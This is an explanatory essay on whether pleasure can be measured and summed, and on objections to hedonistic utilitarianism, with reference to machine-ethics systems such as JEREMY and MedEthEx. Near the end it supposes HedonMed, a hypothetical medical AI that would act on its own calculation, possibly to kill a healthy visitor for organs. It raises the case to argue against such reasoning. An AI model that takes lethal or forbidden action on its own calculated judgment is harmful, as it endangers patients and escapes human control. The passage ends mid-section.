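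In the same interview, Susan Anderson says she expects machines to work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, with each domain having a limited number of relevant features and its own learned principle. Michael Anderson doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee ethical behaviour from systems built by deep learning, the method behind today's language models, because they develop opaquely from unvetted data. A rule like MedEthEx's is short enough for people to check clause by clause and find the verdicts it gets wrong.

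## Can pleasure be measured and compared between people?

JEREMY scores a very pleasurable effect as 2 and a somewhat pleasurable one as 1, but nobody measured anyone's pleasure to get those numbers. If its programmers had scored the strongest feelings as 1.5 and −1.5 instead, the five labels would keep the same order and neutral point, but the host would get different advice about the late party.

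| | Late, strongest = 2 | Late, strongest = 1.5 | Stop at ten, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Guest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour | −1.0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.3 |

The late party now loses, although nobody feels any differently. If the strongest feelings score t and −t, the late party's total is 0.8t + 0.8 − 0.5t, or 0.8 + 0.3t. Stopping at ten involves no strong feelings, so its total stays at 1.3, and the late party wins only if t is more than about 1.67. We know from the words "very" and "somewhat" only that t is more than 1, which isn't enough to determine which option has the higher total.

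The sum therefore needs a cardinal scale with a real zero, not just an order, so that an hour at level 2 is worth exactly two hours at level 1. Everyone's numbers must also be in the same unit. Even with the original scores, the party should end at ten if one of the neighbour's units is worth a little over 1.1 of the host's or the guest's.

A scale of pleasure also presupposes that pleasures have something in common to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls doubts about this arguably the most serious challenge to the view that pleasure is a feeling. Fred Feldman gives the example of a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the salt air and the warmth of the sun, which feel completely different. One reply is that the sensations differ but the pleasantness that accompanies them is the same. Other philosophers think that pleasure involves an attitude. Chris Heathwood holds that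 a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be having it while having it. On that view, measuring pleasure might mean measuring how strongly the person wants the sensation, which a device that detected feelings could miss.

### A scale for one person

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would trace the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The amount of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when an area of this kind is the right total. They call the height of the curve "instant utility", and would get it from people's reports at the time or from bodily signs such as facial expressions. They set three conditions:

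1. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total unchanged.
2. Raising the instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an experience with something that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when the following formula ranks experiences correctly:

Total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

u(t) is the instant utility the person reports at time t, and ∫ means adding up over every moment. The function v converts each report into a value, which never falls as the report rises and is 0 for a neutral report. The reports only have to put moments in the right order and identify the neutral point. If we also require that the better of two experiences stays better when both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, the conversion is unnecessary and the total is the area under the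 reported curve.

Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise the neutral point, as they can with temperature. Hot and cold feel different in kind, but they meet at "neither hot nor cold". Someone who puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer one will eventually report that both hands feel neutral, and the feeling is the same even though the temperatures differ.

A ranking of moments by pleasure can be turned into numerical values because people can trade intensity against time. Suppose the host judges that one hour of a very pleasurable party is worth two hours of a somewhat pleasurable one. Then "very pleasurable" has twice the value of "somewhat pleasurable", and the score of 2 is correct. If an hour and a half of the milder party is enough, the score should be 1.5. The host can therefore at least try to work out the score, which decided the case of the late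 party. If everyone makes the same trade-offs, for displeasure as well as pleasure, the advice changes when one hour of the very pleasurable party is worth one hour and forty minutes of the milder one.

Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, compare this method with the standard one in decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. The standard method uses a person's preferences between gambles instead of time. It gives a scale with meaningful differences but no natural zero. Time supplies a zero, because an experience that lasts no time has no hedonic value. The result is a ratio scale, on which "twice as pleasant" makes sense and only the unit is arbitrary, as when length is measured in metres or feet.

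The third condition is the most contestable. A strenuous walk is more appealing after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis, so it seems wrong to value the afternoon separately from the morning. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the morning changes how the walk feels, which the curve already records. *Back to Kahneman* argues that suitable experiences may be hard to find, because the measurement must capture every relevant aspect of instant utility and the experience must be independent of any others that might be combined with it. A party that people reminisce about for years is not independent of later experiences. Kahneman and colleagues also assume that a person always uses the scale in the same way, but they concede that this probably fails when comparing someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

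The formula counts a pleasure or pain the same whenever it occurs, which supports leaving Bentham's criterion of nearness out of the sum. It does not establish hedonism, because Kahneman and colleagues offer it only for situations in which someone has already judged pleasure and pain relevant to evaluating the outcome.

### What people remember

A user of JEREMY has no curve to consult and has to rely on memory and prediction. Much of the evidence on how well people add up remembered pain comes from patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Kahneman and colleagues describe a 1996 study at a Toronto hospital in which patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments had a correlation of 0.67 with this rating. The examinations lasted 23 minutes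 on average and varied widely in length, but the correlation between duration and the rating was only 0.03.

The same "peak-end" pattern appeared with pleasure. In an earlier experiment, people watched short, plotless films, some of them pleasant, in versions lasting about 45 seconds or two minutes. Once the researchers controlled for peak and final pleasure, duration had almost no relation to how much pleasure people remembered.

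If memory of a painful procedure depends this much on how it ends, a milder ending should improve the memory even when it makes the procedure longer. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this on 682 patients in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. Patients did not know which group they were in.

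| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The differences in final pain and in both measures of memory were statistically significant. The raw difference in return rates was not significant, but the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the extended group when the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings.

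The trial shows that a gentler ending makes patients remember the experience as less painful. It does not show that patients who suffered more remembered less pain, because the two groups probably had about the same total. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended one.

An experiment with cold water, also described by Kahneman and colleagues, is clearer because each person had both experiences. In one trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most of them. The longer trial added pain to the shorter one, yet 22 of 32 participants chose to repeat the longer. People almost always choose the shorter trial when they compare descriptions of the two side by side, so they agree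 that less pain is better, but they don't judge remembered pain by its total amount.

An observer also can't avoid the problem by inferring pleasure from choices, as economists usually do, because these choices followed the faulty memories. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An observer relying on his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

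The neighbour's complaint the morning after the late party is therefore likely to reflect the worst of the noise and how it ended, and six bad hours may get much the same score as two. JEREMY would treat that score as the whole effect, although counting the hours reverses its advice. Predictions of pleasure can also be unreliable. In two experiments, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeated eating or listening.

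Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an experience lasted and how intense it was on average. The Andersons' full formula takes these as separate inputs. The colonoscopy trial gives some support for asking separately, since remembered discomfort correlated with average pain at 0.56 but with duration at only 0.10. Patients' memories therefore kept some information about intensity, and duration can be measured with a clock.

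### Whether two people share a unit

Even with a perfect curve for the host and another for the neighbour, we still wouldn't know how much of one person's pleasure offsets how much of the other's pain. Bentham saw this difficulty but continued to add different people's happiness together. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

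In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth proposed the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit, adapting a method that psychologists such as Gustav Fechner were using to measure sensations. He assumed that these increases were equal for all pleasures and all people. If the host's enjoyment is five noticeable steps above a neutral feeling and the neighbour's misery is ten below it, an hour of the neighbour's misery cancels an hour's enjoyment for two such hosts.

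Edgeworth offered this as a practical axiom. He admitted that calling one pleasure a multiple of another was questionable, but thought people could act on the rule anyway, just as they act on probabilities without settling whether belief is a quantity. The rule gives more units to anyone who makes finer distinctions. If the neighbour is a sound engineer who notices twice as many gradations of noise, the party may not cause twice the misery. Edgeworth accepted unequal capacities. He thought capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and that people with more of it should generally receive more wealth.

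The economist Lionel Robbins argued that no comparison of satisfaction between people is scientific. Robbins (1932) was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. He accepted that an extra pound matters less to a person the more they have. But this concerns only how one person ranks goods, so it does not show that the rich person's last pound brings less satisfaction than the poor person's.

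Robbins argued that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking will not help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction either. He imagined someone who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we could call the claim hateful but could not prove it wrong. He thought that Western democracies assume equal capacities for satisfaction because it is convenient, and he was willing to accept the assumption as a convenience.

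For 53 patients in the 1996 colonoscopy study, an observer rather than the patient estimated the discomfort every minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. An outsider could not have predicted the ratings so well if patients used very different scales, and Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people share a common scale. But the correlation leaves about half of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so people's units could still differ moderately, and a difference of little more than 10 per cent would change the answer in the late party case.

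Robbins could also reply that the observer saw winces and heard groans, which, like blood, are not themselves satisfaction or pain. Edgeworth had relied on a principle from the psychologist Alexander Bain, that we should treat identical outward signs as showing identical inner states. Anyone who rejects this principle will find no evidence for comparisons in any experiment. But rejecting it would also call into question our everyday judgments that other people are in pain at all, because those rely on something like it.

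### What remains without a common unit

Skyrms and Narens ask how much of Bentham's theory makes sense if each person's pleasure can be measured on a ratio scale but nothing fixes the size of one person's unit relative to another's. A comparison is meaningful, in their sense, only if it comes out the same whatever units we choose. Suppose Peter gets 5 units from plan A and 4 from plan B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Both plans total 7. If we express Peter's pleasure in units a hundredth of the size, he gets 500 from A and 400 from B, so A totals 502 and B totals 403. Comparing the totals is therefore not meaningful, because the result changed when only Peter's unit did.

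Rescaling doesn't change which option has the larger product. B wins by 4 × 3 = 12 to 5 × 2 = 10 before rescaling, and by 1,200 to 1,000 after. Multiplying also tends to favour equal shares. Suppose Adam and Eve divide $100, each must get at least $1, Adam's pleasure equals the number of dollars he gets, and Eve's equals the square root of the number she gets. The sum of their pleasures is largest when Adam gets $99, while the product is largest when he gets about $67.

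This method fails when some people gain and others suffer. If everyone is in pain, a planner can multiply the sizes of the pains and choose the smallest product, but this favours unequal shares. Pains of 1 and 20 have a product of 20, so they count as better than pains of 5 and 5, which have a product of 25. Skyrms and Narens found no sensible way to combine one group's pleasure with another's pain, which a decision about the late party requires.

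| Question about the party | What the answer requires | Meaningful without a common unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the evening pleasant on balance for the guest? | A zero | Yes |
| Did the guest enjoy it twice as much as the last one? | A zero and the guest's own unit | Yes |
| Which plan gives the host and guest the larger product, if both enjoy both plans? | A zero for each | Yes |
| Which plan gives them the larger sum, if they disagree? | A common unit | No |
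| Does their pleasure outweigh the neighbour's misery? | A common unit | No |

Multiplying people's values causes another difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Adam values three plans at 1, 3 and 5, and Eve values them at 5, 3 and 1. A coin toss between the first and last plans has an expected value of 3 for each of them, the same as the middle plan. A planner who multiplies before taking expected values values the toss at 5 and the middle plan at 9, and so prefers the middle plan even though Adam and Eve are both indifferent. A planner who takes expected values first values the toss at 3 × 3 = 9, even though each outcome is worth only 5. Skyrms and Narens cite a theorem by John Harsanyi on which a planner who rejects both results and evaluates gambles by expected value must use some version of a sum. Utilitarians therefore have a good reason to add people's values rather than multiply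 them, but they still need the common unit to do so.

The conclusion that sums are meaningless depends on the premise that the units correspond to nothing real. If Edgeworth was right about noticeable increments, or if some other fact determines how one person's pleasure compares with another's, the sum is meaningful. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows how to define a common unit from people's preferences alone. It treats people's utilities as comparable when a single measurement unit fits them all, and gives axioms that justify adding such utilities. But it does not claim that the results reflect how happy anyone feels. A preference-based unit may be enough for an economist who wants to add preferences consistently, but a hedonist needs the unit to track pleasure.

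### Recent work on wellbeing scores

Most current research on comparing wellbeing uses surveys that ask people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction, often from 0 to 10. Life satisfaction differs from pleasure, but scoring it raises the same problems. Fabian and colleagues (2024) write that analysts usually assume that each step on the scale represents an equal change, that different people use the scale in the same way, and that they keep using it the same way over time.

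The first assumption seems to be roughly right. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025), last updated in June 2026, reports experiments in which people departed only mildly from equal steps. It also recalculates more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for departures of this kind. The direction of an effect on wellbeing rarely changed, but its size relative to other effects became unreliable even under modest departures. This is a problem for adding up pleasures, which requires their relative sizes. The host already knows that the noise makes the evening worse for the neighbour and that the music makes it better for the guest, but needs to know which effect is larger.

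The second assumption is less secure. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which should have the same objective answer for everyone, so differences in the answers reveal differences in how people use the scale. These differences were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics. Kaiser (2026) explains in comments on the paper that the method assumes respondents perceive the calibration items alike and that one person's use of the scale is a shifted and stretched version of another's.

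To see how such a correction could work, suppose the host rates two calibration items at 4 and 8, and the neighbour rates the same items at 5 and 7. Two of the neighbour's points cover the same distance as four of the host's, so doubling the neighbour's ratings and subtracting 6 converts them to the host's scale. If the noise lowers the neighbour's rating of the evening from 7 to 4, the converted rating falls from 8 to 2, a loss of six points rather than three.

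Kaiser (2025), evaluating the same paper, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The method also doesn't answer Robbins's objection. The correction shows that the neighbour avoids extreme numbers when rating things that both people can inspect. To apply it to feelings, we have to assume that the neighbour does the same when rating private experiences, and that the same corrected number stands for the same feeling in both people.

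*The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, offers a reason to think that people's happiness scores can be compared. Its hypothesis is that people take 10 out of 10 to mean the greatest happiness that anyone feels, and treat the points below it as equal steps. If the paper's conditions for comparability hold, including that happiness really comes in felt amounts, scores would be comparable on average. That may be enough for a policy that affects thousands of people, because individual differences could cancel out, but they might not cancel out among three people at a party.

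### How exact the comparison has to be

Defenders of the sum can point out that people compare feelings all the time. A parent decides which of two crying children to comfort first, and a host gives the comfortable chair to the guest with a bad back. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes a similar commonsense case against the view that other minds are totally inscrutable, which it attributes to Robbins and most economists after him. But Robbins granted that we make such comparisons continually, and denied only that they are scientific. In a 1938 reply to a fellow economist, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender".

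Rough comparisons are enough when the difference is large. Suppose the neighbour is recovering from surgery and would lose 20 units from the noise instead of 1. The late party gives the host and the guest together only 1.1 units more than stopping at ten, so it would be right only if each of their units were worth more than 18 of the neighbour's. Even the tenfold superiority that Robbins imagined would not justify it. The original case is much closer, and the evidence on pain ratings and survey scores is not precise enough to decide it.

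*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* compares scoring pleasure to a doctor's request to rate pain from 1 to 10. Patients find the question frustrating, but with some urging they usually give a number or a range, such as "between 4 and 6". This is a fair reply to the objection that feelings can't be given numbers. It doesn't show that the numbers can be compared between people, because a doctor can use them to see whether one patient's pain is easing without assuming that another patient's 5 means the same. When a score is a range, the total is also a range. If the neighbour's displeasure is between 2 and 3 on JEREMY's scale, the late party scores between 0.9 and 1.4, so stopping at ten, which scores 1.3, could be better or worse.

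The same work argues that theories with several duties need numbers too, so the difficulty of measuring pleasure is no reason to prefer them. A weighted sum of duties inherits the whole problem whenever one of the duties is to benefit people or avoid harming them, and it also requires comparing a unit of benefit with a broken promise. Learning a rule from cases still requires a scale, since no weights fit MedEthEx's cases until one level of autonomy was given a different score. The argument shows that utilitarians are no worse off than their rivals here, but it doesn't provide a unit of measurement for any of these theories.

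## Can a larger total justify harming a few?

If anyone could measure the pleasure of the host, the guest and the neighbour exactly and in the same unit, the calculation would always give an answer. But the Andersons and Armen gave up the single sum because they thought some of its answers were morally wrong.

### Killing one to save five

Anderson and colleagues thought that hedonistic act utilitarianism is consistent and complete, and that it can be made practical, but that it fails their test of agreement with intuition because it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. In a version philosophers often use, a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. If each of the six can expect another 1,000 units of net pleasure by surviving, killing the visitor preserves 5,000 units and sparing him preserves 1,000. Unless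 some other option does better, the theory then requires the surgeon to kill the visitor, rather than merely permitting it. The visitor doesn't have to be unimportant, because five lives outweigh one even if all six people are equally important to others.

Utilitarians can reply that the killing would have other effects. If people learned of it, they would stay away from hospitals, and if the resulting loss exceeded 4,000 units, the killing would be wrong. Ross's critics gave the same reply about promises, and it has the same weakness here, because the objector can stipulate that the visitor is a recluse and that no one ever finds out about the killing.

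Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, add that the theory conflicts with justice, because what people deserve depends on what they have done, while the theory counts only what will happen. Suppose a host can give a bottle of wine either to a guest who spent the afternoon cooking for the party or to one who slept. The cook would get 3 units of pleasure from it and the sleeper 4. Under the theory, the host should give it to the sleeper, unless rewarding the cook would encourage enough future help to make up the difference.

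In a theory with several duties, a heavier weight on harm could protect the visitor from five patients, though perhaps not from five thousand.

### Three claims that critics can reject separately

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves describes textbook utilitarianism as a combination of three claims. Hedonism is an account of what makes a person's life go well. Additive aggregation is the claim that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Maximising consequentialism is the claim that people ought to produce as much overall good as they can.

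The surgeon's case is mainly an objection to maximising, because someone can agree that five survivors are a better outcome than one and still think that the surgeon must not kill to bring it about.

John Rawls's best-known criticism of utilitarianism, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that it applies to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person, adding up gains and losses. If Ana has a tooth filled, she accepts 10 units of pain now to avoid 12 later, so she herself gains 2. If the neighbour suffers 10 units so that the host can enjoy 12, the total also rises by 2, but nobody has compensated the neighbour. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and Robert Nozick repeated the charge.

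The calculation keeps people distinct in one sense, since it has a row for each of them. But the total is the same whether a cost and its benefit go to the same person or to different people, and Rawls thought this difference should matter.

Tännsjö accepts that it could be right to torture one person if this made many very happy people happier, each by an amount too small to notice. If the torture reduces happiness by a million units and each beneficiary gains a thousandth of a unit, the total rises once there are more than a billion beneficiaries. He calls this the "ultra repugnant conclusion", but still finds hedonistic utilitarianism more plausible overall than its rivals. Other philosophers hold that small benefits to many people never outweigh a grave harm to one, although numbers do count when everyone has something comparably serious at stake.

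Nozick's other objection, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is to hedonism. It uses the experience machine that Roff compared with reward hacking. Suppose Ana's ordinary life would contain 600 units of net pleasure and the machine would give her 1,000. Hedonism implies life in the machine would be better for her. If she reasonably refuses because she wants real friends, not just the feeling of having them, then something besides pleasure matters.

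A hedonistic utilitarian could tell Ana to stay out of the machine for her brother's sake, but Nozick allowed that everyone could plug in, which removes that reason. It is more promising to question her refusal, because Ana may distrust the machine or simply dislike giving up the life she has. To remove the bias toward her current life, we could ask whether she would leave if she learned that she had been in the machine all along. If she would rather stay, her original refusal is weaker evidence that contact with reality matters in itself. Even if Nozick is right, a utilitarian can add up satisfied preferences instead, or count knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, and the surgeon's five patients would still outweigh the visitor.

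### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Bentham told his readers to sum but did not explain why overall good should be a sum. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the version that Greaves sets out, it has three premises:

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
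2. The moral ranking of prospects, by how good they are overall, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require, among other things, that a ranking cover every pair of prospects and contain no cycles. A ranking that satisfies them can be represented by numbers, called utilities, so that a better prospect always has a higher expected utility. The third premise is called Ex-Ante Pareto because it applies to prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Harsanyi's original version covered only prospects that were equally good for everyone, and the stronger version ensures that nobody's good counts negatively.

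The theorem is that if all three premises are true, each person in a fixed population can be assigned a utility scale such that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when its total expected utility is higher.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove it for two people, Ann and Bob, who are to receive fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, meaning it is as good for her as a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut. Suppose also that a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. On the moral scale, a banana each scores 1 and a coconut each scores 0. Suppose a banana for one and a coconut for the other scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

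Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. For Ann, the apple is as good as the 0.6 chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the two prospects are equally good overall, so the moral score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his, with a coconut for whoever misses out. Each person has the same half chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so Ex-Ante Pareto makes the tosses equally good. If x is the moral score of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, then:

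0.5x + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.25

So x is 0.55, the sum of the two separate scores. The addition comes from the arithmetic of probability, and Ex-Ante Pareto connects it to what is good for each person. No step treats Ann and Bob as a single person, so the theorem shows that we can arrive at a sum without that confusion.

In another argument, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the version of the party without durations, the observer would expect 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.47 units, if the party runs late, and 1.3 ÷ 3, or about 0.43, if it stops at ten. The observer would therefore choose the late party, the option with the larger total. Rawls also had people choose principles for society without knowing their own place in it, but he did not let them use probabilities and had them make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to the party,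 his rule would stop it at ten, because the neighbour would then get 0 instead of −1. The observer's reasoning is also open to Rawls's original complaint, because it treats the neighbour's loss as a risk that one person takes for a chance of the host's enjoyment.

### What the premises rule out

Harsanyi's premises exclude the view that small benefits never outweigh a grave harm. Suppose a project will give a million people 1 unit of utility each, except that one of them, chosen at random, will die and lose 500,000 units. Each person's one-in-a-million chance of dying reduces their expected gain by 0.5, so the project is still worth about 0.5 units to each. Ex-Ante Pareto therefore implies that going ahead is better. Every possible outcome consists of one death and 999,999 small benefits. If who dies makes no moral difference, these outcomes are all equally good, so the project can be better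 than doing nothing only if each outcome is better than doing nothing, which means that the small benefits outweigh the death.

People constantly take such risks, for instance when they drive to a party, so the argument is hard to dismiss. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle for outcomes but deny it for uncertain prospects. These critics can say that the project looks good to everyone only because nobody yet knows who will die.

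Another objection targets the axioms for the moral ranking. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces a long debate about the theorem's fairness back to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. In a case like his, two guests have missed the last train and their host has one spare bed. If giving the bed to either guest would be equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than just giving it to one of them. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

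The premises also assume that people agree about probabilities. Suppose the host and the neighbour bet on whether it will rain. Each will win or lose 10 units, each loses 1 more in arranging the bet, and each is 80 per cent sure of winning. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 5 units, so the bet is better by Ex-Ante Pareto. But they will lose 2 units between them whatever the weather. Economists call agreement of this kind spurious unanimity.

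*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that if society follows a Pareto condition and never ranks one option at least as high as another unless at least one member does, it can respect everyone's preferences only if they all share a single estimate of the probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) derives a weighted sum of utilities for people who may leave some uncertain options unranked, but finds the Pareto principle even harder to satisfy than earlier work suggested. Harsanyi's theorem still holds when the risks are known, as in the random death, but these results weaken it as a guide to real decisions, where people disagree about what will happen. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* similarly objects that Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism needs precise information about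 both welfare and probabilities, which people usually lack.

### What the theorem does not prove

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which may not be amounts of well-being. Amartya Sen pressed this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed it. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Bob have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the total is about 3.2. The equal outcome therefore ranks higher, although both contain 10 units of well-being. Ranking outcomes this way is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

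To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs utility to rise in direct proportion to well-being. A certain 5 units of well-being would then be exactly as good for a person as a coin toss for 10 or nothing. If utility is instead the square root of well-being, the certain 5 is better, with a utility of about 2.2 against an expected utility of about 1.6 for the toss. The theorem therefore ties the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life. Many people would refuse a bet that would either double their happiness or leave them with none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for risk neutrality. Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and if there has to be just one, neutrality is the least arbitrary.

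Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" did not clearly refer to one quantity. People could say which of two lives was better but had no definite way to say by how much. She compares this with calling one box twice the size of another, which might mean twice the volume or sides twice as long. If so, Harsanyi was free to measure well-being by utility, because there was no earlier quantity for him to get wrong. This reply is less useful to a hedonist like Edgeworth, who thought that pleasure already comes in definite amounts. For him, whether twice the pleasure has twice the utility is a separate question.

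The theorem also does not determine how large one person's unit of utility should be relative to another's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* shows that Harsanyi's sum and several other rules for combining preferences can all be written as sums that differ only in their implicit choice of unit.

These disputes change little in the case of the hospital visitor. Adding the square roots of the six people's well-being gives about 158 for killing him and 32 for sparing him. The larger gap in the argument is that Harsanyi's theorem ranks prospects from better to worse but doesn't establish that a surgeon may kill to bring about the better one. That conclusion also requires maximising consequentialism, which says that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

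### Accepting the verdict or explaining the intuition

A defender of maximising can accept the hard cases, as J. J. C. Smart did in his half of the book by Smart and Williams. He discussed H. J. McCloskey's example of a sheriff whose only way to prevent a riot that would kill hundreds is to have an innocent man executed. Smart thought such cases would be rare, because lies of this kind tend to come out and do great damage. But he admitted they are possible, and that a utilitarian would then have to commit the injustice. He was unhappy with this consequence but kept the theory, since the alternative in such a case is even greater misery.

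R. M. Hare tried to explain why the verdict seems so wrong by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, with full information and enough time, people should choose the act with the best consequences. At the intuitive level, where they spend nearly all their lives, they should follow simple rules against killing, lying and breaking promises, and feel strongly about them. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, by the ethicists Lucas and Comstock, quotes Gary Varner's comparison of such rules to an aircraft's instrument landing system, which keeps pilots on course when they cannot see the runway.

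A strong rule against killing could save lives. Suppose the surgeon believes that killing the visitor will save five patients, and has probability p of being right. Killing him saves 5p lives on average and ends one, so it does more good than harm only if p is above 0.2. People who have convinced themselves that they should kill someone may well be wrong more than four times in five. If they are, a surgeon who would never consider killing will save more lives than one who calculates. People's fear of surgeons who might kill them would strengthen the case for the rule.

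On Hare's account, people have good reason to be horrified by the surgeon, but their horror is not evidence about an imaginary case in which the killing is certain to save five and nobody will ever know. This is a plausible explanation of where the intuition comes from, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken. Someone who accepts Ross's duties can say that people are horrified because killing the visitor is wrong.

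Hare's two levels also give less protection when the agent is a machine. Lucas and Comstock imagine HedonMed, a future medical system that follows rules of thumb only until it has the time and information to finish its calculation, and then acts on the result. If people should refuse to kill the visitor because they calculate badly, that reason does not apply to a system that calculates well.

### Does the appeal to exceptions beg the question?

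The Andersons prefer Ross's duties partly because they allow for "needed exceptions" to any single principle. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question. People do make exceptions to maximising in everyday judgements, but the theories differ on whether those exceptions are justified, so nobody should treat them as data.

The charge is partly fair. Anyone who counts sparing the visitor as a strength of Ross's theory has already decided that the visitor should be spared. But the Andersons and Armen stated that a theory should agree with ethicists' intuitions, and a utilitarian whose theory fails that test has to dispute the test. Lucas and Comstock do so only in part. They agree that moral theory should begin with considered judgements, and in their published abstract they recommend their theory because it gives "intuitively correct" answers in well-established cases, including EthEl's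 decisions about reminders. If that agreement supports their theory, conflicts with intuition in other cases should count against it.

Their own theory, satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, may not protect the visitor from a painless death. It requires an adequate act to make some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness", but a painless death ends his pleasure without causing him displeasure. Read literally, the condition allows the surgeon to kill a recluse secretly and painlessly. It rules this out only if lost pleasure counts as a cost.

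It then needs a baseline, because a loss is always relative to something. In Lucas and Comstock's own example, Paul has a small, tolerable pain, and Peter will die without the same medicine that would relieve Paul. They write that a doctor following their theory would not hesitate to put Peter first. But if the baseline is that Paul gets the medicine, giving it to Peter is inadequate because Paul loses his relief. If the baseline is that nobody gets it, both choices are adequate, since each helps one man and leaves the other no worse off. The doctor could then relieve Paul and let Peter die. Comparing totals would require the doctor to save Peter, but neither baseline does.

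### Is a theory with that condition still a sum?

The host could spend the evening in three ways, with the effects below measured against having nobody round.

| Plan | Host | Guest | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet dinner | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Loud party | 10 | 10 | −1 | 19 |

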